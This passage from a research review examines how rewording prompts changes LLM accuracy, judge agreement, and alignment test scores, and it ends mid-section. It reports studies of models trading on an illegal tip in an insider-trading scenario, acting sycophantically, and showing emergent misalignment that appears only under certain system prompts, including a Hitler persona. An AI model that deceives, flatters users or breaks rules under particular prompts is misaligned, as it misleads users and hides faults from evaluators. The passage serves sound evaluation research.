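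Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, avoid this problem by measuring consistency, which is how often a model gives its own most common answer across variants of a question. A consistency of 1 means that every variant got the same answer. They tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three sets of factual questions and three sets of opinion questions, including the World Values Survey.

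| Kind of change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Layout | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Different labels for the options | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The first row is doubtful. A question's most common answer is at least as common as its right answer, so average consistency can't be lower than average accuracy. A consistency of 0.49 on the factual questions would therefore mean that the models got at most 49% of them right after the options were reordered. That seems unlikely, because the questions include some from ARC, on which Gemma 2 reached 90% under some templates in tests by Hua and colleagues. Kamal and colleagues describe converting replaced labels back to the original letters, but for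 reordered options they mention only keeping track of the correct answer. If their software compared letters instead of the options themselves, a model that always chose the same option would look unstable. This explanation would also fit *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, where reordering affected a closed model hardly more than noise did.

The rest of the table looks sound. Without the first row, opinion questions are less stable than factual ones, averaging about 0.86 against 0.91, and the difference is largest for layout. Kamal and colleagues conclude that a single answer to a political or value question is not good evidence of a stable belief.

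Spelling mistakes seem to have a mild effect in the tests by Kamal and colleagues but a harmful one in those by Romanou and colleagues. The two studies may not conflict, because Kamal and colleagues added only small mistakes, while Romanou and colleagues took the worst result from a group that also included deleted, merged and split words. Romanou and colleagues also found that the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B fell more or less steadily as the number of typos rose. When they combined two different edits, Qwen 3 8B's MMLU accuracy fell by up to about 45%.

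Among paraphrases, sentence structure can matter more than vocabulary. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tests several versions of one text-labelling prompt for business research. Results from a version with rearranged clauses differed from those of the other versions by 8 to 28 percentage points. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. This is only one prompt, so it is weak evidence of a general pattern, and the case of "excludes" and "lacks" shows that a synonym can sometimes matter a lot.

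### Size and reasoning

Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (weights). On GSM8K, the share of problems with conflicting results fell from 48% for the smallest model to 16% for the largest, and most of that drop had occurred by 14 billion parameters. Some of it must come from accuracy, which rose from 63% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest, because a model that is rarely wrong can give conflicting results on only a few problems. Letting the models reason at length before answering also made them more accurate and more consistent.

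*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) also reports that larger models are more consistent when the same question appears in different answer formats, though a clear gap remains between success in one format and success in all of them. Romanou and colleagues found a less regular pattern. Averaged over the four kinds of edit, Llama 3.1 8B lost 11.5 points and Llama 3.1 70B lost 5.7, but Qwen 3 8B lost more (6.6) than the smaller Qwen 3 4B (4.6). Step-by-step reasoning greatly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's errors, but its loss when words were edited fell only from 2.8 points to 2.4.

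*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, the study of models that rate a robot's progress from images, found the opposite pattern. Larger models tended to be less stable when the prompt was paraphrased. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 more stable but made Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model less stable. The type of task may explain the difference, since accuracy does not limit how much a rating can change.

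Another explanation is that sensitivity peaks while a model is partway through learning something. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, told Qwen3.5 models of five sizes to do the reverse of a familiar task, such as choosing a wrong option in a multiple-choice test, and phrased each instruction in three ways. On a reading-comprehension set, the smallest model ignored the instruction on 96% of the questions it could answer, and the largest on 4%. Phrasing mattered most for the models in between, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, which followed the instruction only some of the time. Faghih and colleagues similarly found that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the gap between a model's accuracy and the share of questions it got right under every wording was widest for models of middling accuracy. If sensitivity rises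 and then falls as ability grows, studies that sample different parts of the range will reach different conclusions about whether larger models are less sensitive.

Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase the question before answering it. On SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models. GPT-4.1's share rose from 39.4% to 41.8%. They present this as a way to recover knowledge that a single wording misses. For several models, however, it mostly turned "I don't know" into wrong answers. Qwen 3 8B's correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0%, while its wrong answers rose from 48% to 76%.

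### People given the same instructions

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* notes the long-standing finding that people, too, can give different answers to equivalent survey questions. If rewording the instructions changes human annotators' answers as much as it changes models' answers, it is harder to call the models' sensitivity a defect.

*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) compares how rewording instructions affects the answers of models and people. Five open models judged texts for offensiveness, politeness, irony or emotion, giving 100 answers per text under each version of the instructions. For offensiveness and emotion, ten people also judged each text under each of ten versions. Li and colleagues measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the answers under the original instructions and those under each variant, which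 is zero when the two sets have the same mix of answers.

The average distance was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. This doesn't show that people are more sensitive, because ten answers give a much rougher picture of a distribution than 100, so the human figure contains more chance variation. The human distance also hardly depended on the instructions. For offensiveness, swapping a conjunction in the instructions gave a human distance of 0.31, and reversing the order of the labels gave 0.32. For the models, swapping the conjunction gave 0.03 to 0.10, and reversing the labels gave 0.18 to 0.48. Across all the variants, the standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models.

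A statistical test on the human answers alone found significant changes under five of nine variants for offensiveness and three of nine for emotion. Changing the set of labels shifted the answers of both people and models, which is reasonable because it changes the task. People's answers also changed significantly when the label order was reversed for offensiveness and when labels were misspelt for emotion, although Li and colleagues conclude that typos and reversed order affect people less than models. The test treats all answers as independent, but each person rated about 20 texts and worked under only one version per task, so differences between groups of people could be mistaken for effects of wording.

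The gap is larger when models grade other models' answers. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, five equivalent versions of each grading prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. When a model graded repeatedly with one unchanged prompt and almost no randomness, agreement was 0.89. Across the reworded prompts it averaged 0.40 in the paper's main table, though the text also gives 0.24. Ten freelance annotators working from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. The models' agreement was highest when they checked an answer against evidence (0.69) and lowest when they judged the overall quality of a reply in a conversation (0.26).

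However, wording may not be the main source of instability in ordinary use. When Subasic and colleagues sampled the models' tokens with the usual amount of randomness, agreement between runs of the same prompt was only 0.39, about as low as when the prompt was reworded. They also give little support for their claim that the problem persists in frontier models. They compare GPT-4o's scores with GPT-5.1's, which tests whether the two models agree, not whether GPT-5.1's verdict stays the same when the prompt changes.

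*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares texts that three human coders all labelled the same way with texts on which at least one coder differed. Models often changed their labels between prompts more on the second group, so part of the sensitivity reflects real ambiguity in the texts. But the strength and direction of this pattern varied between models.

The same change of answer can therefore be a defect in one case and reasonable in another. If people also disagree about whether a sentence is offensive, a model that changes its label with the wording is giving one of several defensible answers. Changing the label because the options came in a different order is much harder to defend when people barely respond to order. The human comparison hardly matters for questions with one right answer. GPT-4.1 should give the same date for an event however the user asks,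 even if some people would not.

### Why finished models cannot reveal the cause

These studies all show that answers vary with wording, but they test models only after training. GPT-5, for example, goes through several stages of training, and its loss of 5.7 points under paraphrase could come from any of them. Measuring whether an intervention increases sensitivity also requires the model's scores from before the intervention.

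Comparing different finished models does not isolate the effect of training on sensitivity. Ceballos-Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues (2024), in *Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings*, had medical doctors write prompts for clinical tasks and tried them on seven models. Performance varied substantially with the phrasing for all seven. When the task was to predict which patients would die, the differences in performance between demographic groups also varied substantially. Models specially trained on clinical data were more sensitive than general ones, but the clinical training may not be the cause, because the two groups may differ in other ways, such as the model each developer started from.

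Sun and colleagues come closer to testing the effect of tuning, because they link sensitivity to the particular phrasings used in a model's instruction tuning. But they compare two sets of instructions on the same tuned model. A tuned model can do much better with familiar phrasings than with unfamiliar ones and still handle both better than it did before tuning.

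## Tests of honesty, sycophancy and misconduct under reworded prompts

Most of the experiments so far scored answers as right or wrong. Alignment tests instead score behaviour, such as whether a model lies, flatters the user or breaks the law under pressure. If those scores also change with wording, a test on a single prompt can't show whether an alignment method fixed the behaviour or only changed the reply to that prompt.

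### Three behaviours under 26 rewordings

In mid-2026, a group of trainees on an AI safety course spent five days testing whether rewording prompts changes alignment scores. They used existing tests of honesty and of whether models try to persuade people, plus their own test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of the prompts, from typos and formatting changes to shifts in tone and framing. The trainees ran 14 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Opus 4.8, 20 times on each original prompt and four times on each variation. Other models judged the replies.

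Stronger models did not change less under rewording, and changes of tone did not matter more than typos, although the trainees had expected both. Most effects varied by model and by test. In the sycophancy test, nearly every model's score moved more under rewording than it did between repeats of the original prompt. The honesty and persuasion tests showed this less clearly. Only hypothetical framing had a consistent effect. It raised sycophancy, and more so in weaker models, although a few weak Llama models account for much of that trend.

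The project was too small to show how large the effects are. It used two original prompts each for honesty and persuasion, and three for sycophancy. A model's honesty score under one variation is based on eight replies, so if the model lies half the time, chance alone gives that score a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. Many scores on the original prompts were already close to 0 or 1, so they could move in only one direction. With 26 variations and three tests, a few effects would also look significant by chance, and the trainees admit that they may be cherry-picking the hypothetical result. A hypothetical framing also changes more than the wording, because it implies that nothing real depends on the answer.

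### An insider-trading scenario in 36 versions

*Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), a study for the Aithos Foundation, reports a larger experiment with a single scenario and many more runs. In the scenario, which Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues published in 2023, the model plays a trading agent for a company that faces bankruptcy. It receives an illegal tip about a merger and can choose whether to trade on it. Henselmans and Prinzhorn made 36 versions by changing names, sentence structure, punctuation and formatting, or by rewriting the whole scenario. They ran seven models 300 times on each version.

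GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never traded on the tip under any version. DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 235B often did, and three of these went from no violations under one version to between 70% and 88% under another. Llama 3.3's violation rate also varied with the name of the company it worked for. It was 77% at WhiteStone Inc, the original name, 88% at Phoenix Asset Management, 53% at Granite Capital and 43% at Meridian Partners.

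Chance can't explain gaps this large. With 300 runs, a violation rate has a standard error of at most 3 percentage points. Henselmans and Prinzhorn compared the spread over 36 versions with the spread over six repeats of the original, which is a little unfair because spread grows with the number of scores. But even over 36 versions, chance would typically produce a spread of at most about 12 points, far below the 89 points they found for Llama 3.3.

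The versions may not all mean the same thing. Henselmans and Prinzhorn print an excerpt from one full rewrite that changes the stock's loss from 7% to 8%, adds that the announcement will come "tomorrow", and renames the AI agent from Alpha to Gekko, the surname of the insider trader in the film *Wall Street*. A model that breaks the law more often under that name may be playing the part the prompt seems to give it. Changes to wording and grammar had the largest effects in the study, but some of those effects may come from changes in content like these. The company names are cleaner evidence because little else changes with them. Henselmans and Prinzhorn acknowledge that the three models that never broke the law may behave differently in other scenarios.

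All four models that traded on the tip did so more often under the published wording than they did on average under the new wordings. Libert and Henselmans (2026), in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Public View*, followed up with 200 new versions in four length groups, from much shorter than the original to much longer, and ran each version 100 times per model. Qwen 3 violated the rule in about 31% of runs on the published wording and at similar rates on versions of similar length, but almost never on much shorter or much longer ones. Llama 3.3 violated it in more than 85% of runs on the published wording and came close to zero only on much shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 never violated it.

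Libert and Henselmans suspect that the training data of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 included the published scenario, which may have made the models more sensitive to it. Their own results make this doubtful, because Claude Haiku 3, which they believe had no access to the scenario, also broke the rule most on the published wording and versions of similar length. The published text may simply be good at provoking the behaviour, which would make it a natural choice for a paper about misconduct. Much shorter versions may also leave out some of the pressure on the agent, and Scheurer and colleagues had already shown that reducing the pressure changes the violation rate.

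### How the user asks for agreement

Sycophancy is harder to separate from wording, because a user's phrasing often reveals what answer they want. *SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, 2026) gave nine open models the same personal situations with different social cues. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress often made the models more sycophantic, and an instruction to judge independently made them less so. These cues add information, so they aren't strictly rewordings. The paper's sensitivity score also rises when a model follows the instruction to judge independently, even though a developer would want it to do so.

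*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) shows that a small change in the neutral question can reverse the result of a sycophancy test. Parikh asked 106 models to confirm 20 everyday choices, such as naming a cat Luna or Willow, and allowed only yes or no answers. He asked about each option in turn, so a model with a firm preference would say yes half the time. For each choice, he compared a neutral question with a confident version ("Luna is the better choice, right?") and a tentative one ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?"). He repeated the whole test in three wordings.

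| Neutral question | Yes to neutral question | Yes to "right?" | Yes to "maybe?" | Models that agree significantly less with "right?" than with the neutral question | Models that agree significantly more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% | 35 | 8 |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% | 14 | 12 |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% | 81 | 0 |

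If sycophancy means agreeing more when the user adds "right?", twelve models are sycophantic under the second wording and none are under the third. Adding "right?" lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement by 19 points under the first wording and 51 points under the third. Under the second, the model hardly ever said yes to anything, so "right?" could not lower its score. Parikh attributes most of the difference between wordings to how often models say yes to the neutral question. Some of that variation is reasonable, since a model can approve of both cats' names as something to "go with" but can't call both of them better.

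Under the first wording, newer models resisted "right?" more than older ones in five of six model families. But the same models gave way when the user stated a decision. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement by 24 points on average and increased it in 105 of the 106 models. Parikh cites Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), who found in *Ask Don't Tell* that sycophancy rises as users move from questions to statements to expressions of conviction. The newer models fit that pattern for a stated decision but not for "right?".

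### Moral and value questions

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers measure whether a model gives the same verdict when the prompt is reworded. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

| Change | Verdicts that flipped |
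|---|---|
| Small edits, such as removing a sentence or adding a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Retelling the story from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt (text that the developer places before the user's message) | 22.5% |
| Removing the instructions and letting the model reply freely | 55.0% |

The last three rows come from a smaller sample of 100 unedited stories. In the last row, another model inferred the verdict from free text, which adds errors.

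Small edits probably changed some verdicts, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that their effect is largely within noise. They base this on the models disagreeing with themselves on 8.3% of stories when nothing changed, but that rate isn't comparable to the rate at which verdicts flipped after edits. A story counts toward the 8.3% if any one of three runs differs from the others, whereas each edited story ran once and was compared with the most common verdict of those three runs. Measured the second way, noise would be between a third and two thirds of 8.3%, or about 3% to 5.5%. The effect of edits is clearest for GPT-4.1, whose verdicts flipped on 7.3% of edited stories although its three runs differed on only 3.9% of unedited ones.

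Changes that people might also respond to had larger effects. Telling a story in the third person removes the narrator's request to be judged, and a model that answers freely often gives advice without assigning blame. Models blamed the narrator in 38% of verdicts in the standard format and 9% in free replies. A developer could read the lower figure as leniency or even sycophancy, although the models and stories were the same.

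Recent models look steadier on medical dilemmas. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 cases with two defensible treatments. They reworded the phrases that express a patient's wishes or interests, at five levels from light edits to complete rewrites, and ran each version ten times. At every level, the models departed from their usual choice in under 9% of runs on average, compared with 3% with an unchanged prompt. When the phrases expressed the opposite values, the choices changed far more often, as they should.

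Chandak and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the paraphrases and the repeats. But their test compares the ranks of flip rates, so it can miss a few cases that flip often if most cases never flip. Those few cases could raise the average flip rate from 3% to several times that.

Values can also depend much more on the setting than on the wording. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares how models rate countries on various traits in different deployment contexts. Paraphrasing produced significant shifts in 10% of comparisons, while changing the context did so in 37%. Context still had an effect after paraphrasing, but the number of comparisons in which it was significant rose from 22 to 31 out of 60.

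### Models that misbehave only under some prompts

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three ways to prevent this and found that, with each, the misbehaviour could remain but appear only under particular prompts.

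The first method mixes the insecure code with examples of good chat behaviour. On a standard set of open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of its training examples were insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues then asked the same questions with a system prompt that told the model to write its answer inside a Python template. The rate for that model rose to 25%, and a model trained on only 20% insecure code reached 22%. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers under this system prompt, so the template alone did not cause them.

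Another method is to train the model on good behaviour after the insecure code. After 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 0.1% of the standard questions and 0.41% of those with the template. The training removed nearly all of the bad behaviour under both prompts, though the difference between them persisted.

The third method, inoculation prompting, adds a system prompt requesting the bad behaviour to the training examples, to make the model less likely to learn it as a general habit. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's identity when a question asks for a certain answer format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of replies to these questions. With inoculation, it rarely did so in most training runs, but the rate was close to 100% when the system prompt from training was present. Milder prompts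 also triggered the behaviour, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. Models without inoculation showed no consistent pattern across these prompts.

The intervention made the behaviour depend much more on the system prompt, which is close to a case of added sensitivity. But the system prompts are different instructions rather than rewordings of one, and the results varied greatly between training runs. A second inoculation prompt suppressed the behaviour except under system prompts very close to it.

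### What a before-and-after test can get wrong

Suppose a team measures how often Llama 3.3 commits insider trading in a prompt set at Phoenix Asset Management, applies a method that does nothing, and measures again with the prompt set at Meridian Partners. The violation rate falls from 88% to 43% because the prompt changed, but the team reports that its method halved misconduct. A team might change the prompt between tests in case the old one has leaked into the training data.

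The same error can come from the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that one judge model labelled more replies harmful under some instructions than under others with the same meaning. The stricter version described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", and a more lenient one described it as a "senior AI safety evaluator". If the judge's instructions change between the two measurements, a safer score may only reflect a more lenient judge.

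Keeping every prompt the same avoids these errors, but the method may still work only on the tested wording. Qwen 3 broke the insider-trading rule in 31% of runs under the published wording and almost never under much shorter or longer versions. Training could reduce the 31% to zero without changing the model's behaviour under those other versions. Missing a problem that appears only under untested wording is more dangerous. A team that checked Dubiński and colleagues' models only on the standard questions would conclude that mixing in good examples had prevented the misalignment, and would miss the 22% to 25% rate under the coding template.

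Parikh raises the same problem for sycophancy. If developers train a model on requests like "Luna is the better choice, right?", a test that always uses that form will make the model seem no longer sycophantic while it still gives way to a hesitant user. He suggests using a new form of the request for each model release. To compare models before and after training, developers would have to test the older model on the new form too, or the change of form could again look like an effect of training.

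## Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning could lower prompt sensitivity if practice on many kinds of request teaches a model to ignore differences in phrasing, or raise it if practice on a few standard phrasings makes the model's good behaviour depend on them. Sadrieh reviews earlier work and concludes that standard instruction tuning raises average scores and leaves sensitivity largely unchanged. One newer comparison found lower sensitivity in almost every chat model, and another found that the effect depends on the model and on the training instruction.

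### Base models and their released chat versions

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models, including 15 base models and the chat versions their developers released. They measured how a model combines the words of a question, which can change with the prompt template even when the answer stays the same.

They explain it with the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" is an idiom for a beginner. Neither word suggests a beginner without the other. To measure the joint effect, they replace words with a placeholder token and record a score v, the log odds that the model gives to the correct next token. With the rest of the sentence masked, the interaction between the two words is

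I(green, hand) = v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither)

Suppose v is −3 when both words are masked, −2.8 when only "green" is visible, −2.9 when only "hand" is visible, and 1 when both are. "Green" adds 0.2 by itself and "hand" adds 0.1, which leaves 3.7 that only the pair can explain. For any set of words S, the formula is

I_S = Σ_{S′⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|S′|} v(S′)

The interactions of all the sets, added to the score with everything masked, give exactly the model's score for the full sentence. They are therefore a complete breakdown of the score. (The full method also includes interactions that need only one of several words to be present.)

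One test question asks which of four animals does not lay eggs: chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles. The question and options have 13 words, so computing the interactions between the words takes 8,192 masked versions for each template. When the template said "ANSWERS" and "ANSWER" instead of "Answers" and "Answer", the model switched from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

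Interaction-based prompt sensitivity (IPS) averages such changes. It rescales the interactions so that their sizes run from 0 to 1 and keeps those above 0.1 under at least one of two templates. For each of these it computes

|I_S(T) − I_S(T′)| / ½(|I_S(T)| + |I_S(T′)|)

where T and T′ are the templates, and then averages over interactions, pairs of templates and questions. The "lay eggs" interaction scores 0.03. An interaction that doubles scores 0.67, and one that changes sign scores 2, the maximum, however small the change. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75 on ARC, so even the steadiest had very unstable interactions by this measure.

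The table gives the scores on ARC for seven of the 15 pairs.

| Model | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.716 | 1.691 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.628 | 1.541 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.507 | 1.433 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.655 | 1.473 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1.752 | 1.631 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.578 | 1.368 |
| OLMoE 7B | 1.711 | 1.723 |

The chat version scored lower in 14 of the 15 pairs, all except OLMoE. The average fall was 0.09, or about 5%. The count drops to 13 pairs if the cut-off for interactions is lowered from 0.1 to 0.05, and rises to 15 if the cut-off is raised to 0.2. Size could matter more than tuning, since Llama 2's base model improved by 0.21 between 7 and 70 billion parameters, while chat tuning improved the smallest version by only 0.03.

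The templates on ARC differed only in capital letters, colons and the marks after option letters. Qin and colleagues also paraphrased open-ended instructions, for example changing "bald or balding" to "losing their hair or bald", and again found chat models less sensitive.

The result depends on the measure. Qin and colleagues also compared the models' final-layer activations under different templates. The chat version was steadier in only 7 of 15 pairs by cosine similarity, and in 9 by distance. They conclude that activation distances are too coarse, since a small shift can flip an answer and a large one can leave it unchanged. They support IPS by showing that models with lower IPS also give the same answer more often across templates.

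Comparing each pair measures the combined effect of every training stage between the base and chat versions. Qin and colleagues credit supervised fine-tuning, but some chat models, such as Llama 2's, also went through RLHF. Developers may also have included multiple-choice questions in similar formats in their training data, which would make a model more consistent on this test but not in general. Each base model has only one chat version, so the comparison cannot show how much the result would vary if the developer repeated the training.

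### Instruction tuning under controlled conditions

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), the team that proposed POSIX, did their own tuning in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, so they knew exactly what changed. They tuned each of five base models, of 1 to 8 billion parameters, separately on three datasets of 1,000, 52,000 and 150,000 examples.

Chatterjee and colleagues found that models tuned in the usual way often had limited robustness to changes in the prompt, and they blame the training objective. Usually, developers train the model to predict the response and ignore its predictions of the prompt. They tried a more general form:

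loss = −(1/N) [λₚ Σ log P(prompt tokens) + λᵣ Σ log P(response tokens)]

Here N is the number of tokens that count, and λₚ and λᵣ are the weights on the prompt and the response. The usual method sets λₚ = 0 and λᵣ = 1. They tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 on five models and three datasets, for a total of 525 training runs. A moderate weight on the response made models more robust to small changes in the prompt. They suspect that full weight encourages a model to memorise patterns of response. If so, some of a tuned model's sensitivity is an avoidable side effect of the usual method of instruction tuning. This does not conflict with the lower sensitivity of released chat models, since a chat model can be less sensitive than its base model but more sensitive than it would have been with different tuning.

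### One model before and after a narrow task

Choi ran the most carefully controlled test, but started with models that were already instruction-tuned and trained them further on a single task, deciding whether a passage is relevant to a search query. The results therefore show the effect of further, narrow fine-tuning on a chat model, rather than the effect of turning a base model into a chat model.

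The main models were Qwen3 at 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Choi trained them on 10,000 pairs of queries and passages with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals unchanged. Each run used one instruction throughout. Instruction A simply asks whether the passage answers the query, and instruction B gives a long, strict definition of relevance. Instruction C, used only with the largest Qwen3, falls between them in length and strictness. Choi ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

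For the test, each model ranked 100 candidate passages per query under ten paraphrased instructions, none of which matched a training instruction word for word. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the ranking. Sensitivity is again the standard deviation of the score across the paraphrases.

| Model | Before training | After training with A | After training with B |
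|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

In the two smaller Qwen3 models, sensitivity fell by 54% to 71%, and the 95% confidence intervals for the decreases exclude zero. Average scores also rose, from 0.37 to 0.52 for the smallest model with instruction A.

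The smallest model also shows that the effect of training can depend on wording without making the model more sensitive to it. Training with instruction A raised its score most (by 0.28) under the paraphrase that had done worst before training and least (by 0.07) under the one that had done best, which narrowed the gap between them.

At 8 billion parameters, sensitivity fell after training with instruction A and rose after training with B. Neither change is statistically reliable by itself, but the difference between them is. The model was more sensitive by 0.0103 after training with B than after training with A (confidence interval 0.0021 to 0.0173), and the difference had the same sign in all three seeds. Training with instruction C raised sensitivity relative to A by almost the same amount. Gemma showed a similar but unreliable difference, and Mistral showed none.

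The rise with instruction B seems to have come from three paraphrases. After training, seven of the ten scored between 0.729 and 0.746, but the other three reached only 0.690, 0.712 and 0.715. The lowest was a bare question, "Does the passage answer the query?", which scored slightly worse than before training. Perhaps the model had learned to rely on the detailed definition in B. Choi doesn't claim this, because the three training instructions differ in both length and strictness.

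The large falls in the small models could also come from learning the task itself. After thousands of examples of one task, a model can do it without relying much on the instruction. That would make it steady under paraphrases of this instruction and might make it worse at following a different one. Choi's test can't distinguish this from a better understanding of instructions.

### A second task and two ways of reading the answer

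Choi repeated the test on product search with Qwen3 8B and ten new instructions, this time collecting the answers in two ways. Under free generation, the model wrote its answer and a program checked whether it began with "Relevant" or "Irrelevant". Under forced choice, the program picked whichever of the two labels had the higher probability.

| Method | Before training | After training with instruction 1 | After training with instruction 10 |
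|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Training appears to have made the model more sensitive to prompt wording when measured with free generation, but to have made little difference or helped when measured with forced choice. Badly formatted answers can't explain this discrepancy, because the model wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time. Average accuracy was also nearly the same under both methods.

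The changes are tiny, though. The accuracies before training are all multiples of 1/600, so the test probably had 600 items. If so, a change of 0.002 in the standard deviation corresponds to about one item. Choi gives no confidence intervals for this task.

The test set here included the training instructions, which affects the interpretation of the free-generation result. After training with instruction 1, accuracy under that instruction rose from 64.8% to 70.3%, while the gap between the best and worst of the other nine shrank from 3.2 to 2.6 points. The higher overall figure therefore mostly reflects higher accuracy on the instruction used in training. After training with instruction 10, however, the gap among the other nine grew from 3.2 to 4.6 points, so results for the same model and task depended on the wording of the training instruction.

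### Training meant to reduce sensitivity

If ordinary tuning can't be relied on to reduce sensitivity to prompt wording, developers can train for consistency directly. The simplest approach is to show the model each example in several wordings. Prompt-agnostic fine-tuning (PAFT) uses paraphrases from a commercial model and switches to a new paraphrase every few training steps. Other methods add a penalty for inconsistency. Sadrieh's thesis compares these approaches on four base models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 8B. Sadrieh trained the models on 48 datasets, each in several templates, and tested them on 11 datasets with types of task that were not in the training data.

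A method called PPCL penalises differences in output. For each example, it takes the model's probabilities for the next token, averages them over the correct response, and compares the averages between templates:

loss = prediction loss + λ · average JS(p̄ₗ, p̄ₗ′)

Here p̄ₗ and p̄ₗ′ are the averaged probabilities under two templates, JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

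Contrastive instruction tuning (CoIN) acts on the activations instead. It takes the activation vector h for an example in one wording, the vector h⁺ for the same example in another wording, and the vectors h⁻ for different examples. Its penalty is

−log [ exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(h, h⁻)/τ)) ]

where sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant. The penalty is small when the two wordings of one example have similar activations and the different examples do not.

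Sadrieh scored each model by how much its result on a single question varies across templates. If answers are marked right or wrong, a question the model gets right under half the templates has a variance of 0.25, the maximum. Sadrieh excluded questions the model gets wrong under every template, because otherwise a weak model would look stable.

Mixing all the templates in random order gave the best average scores on three of the four models, beating training on a single template by 1.4 to 2.6 points. PAFT's schedule scored best only on Llama 3.2 1B. Neither method reliably reduced the variance on individual questions. But in a separate test on the two small models, variance fell as the number of training templates grew, and each added template reduced it less.

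PPCL did best on Llama 3.1 8B but had the highest variance of any method on both Qwen models. On the Llama models, it made outputs agree across templates on familiar tasks, but this advantage disappeared on new tasks. CoIN was steadier than PPCL, but simple mixing nearly always matched or beat CoIN.

In its standard form, CoIN compares activations at the last token of the correct answer, which the model doesn't have when a user asks a question. Sadrieh therefore moved the comparison to the last token of the prompt. On the two small models, this raised the measured alignment between wordings from 0.21 and 0.08 to 0.61 on both. The answers did not become steadier, and the average score on Qwen3 0.6B fell by 4.4 points. Across the other methods, closer alignment at that token had gone with better scores, but training for it directly did not improve them.

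### Conflicts between wordings during training

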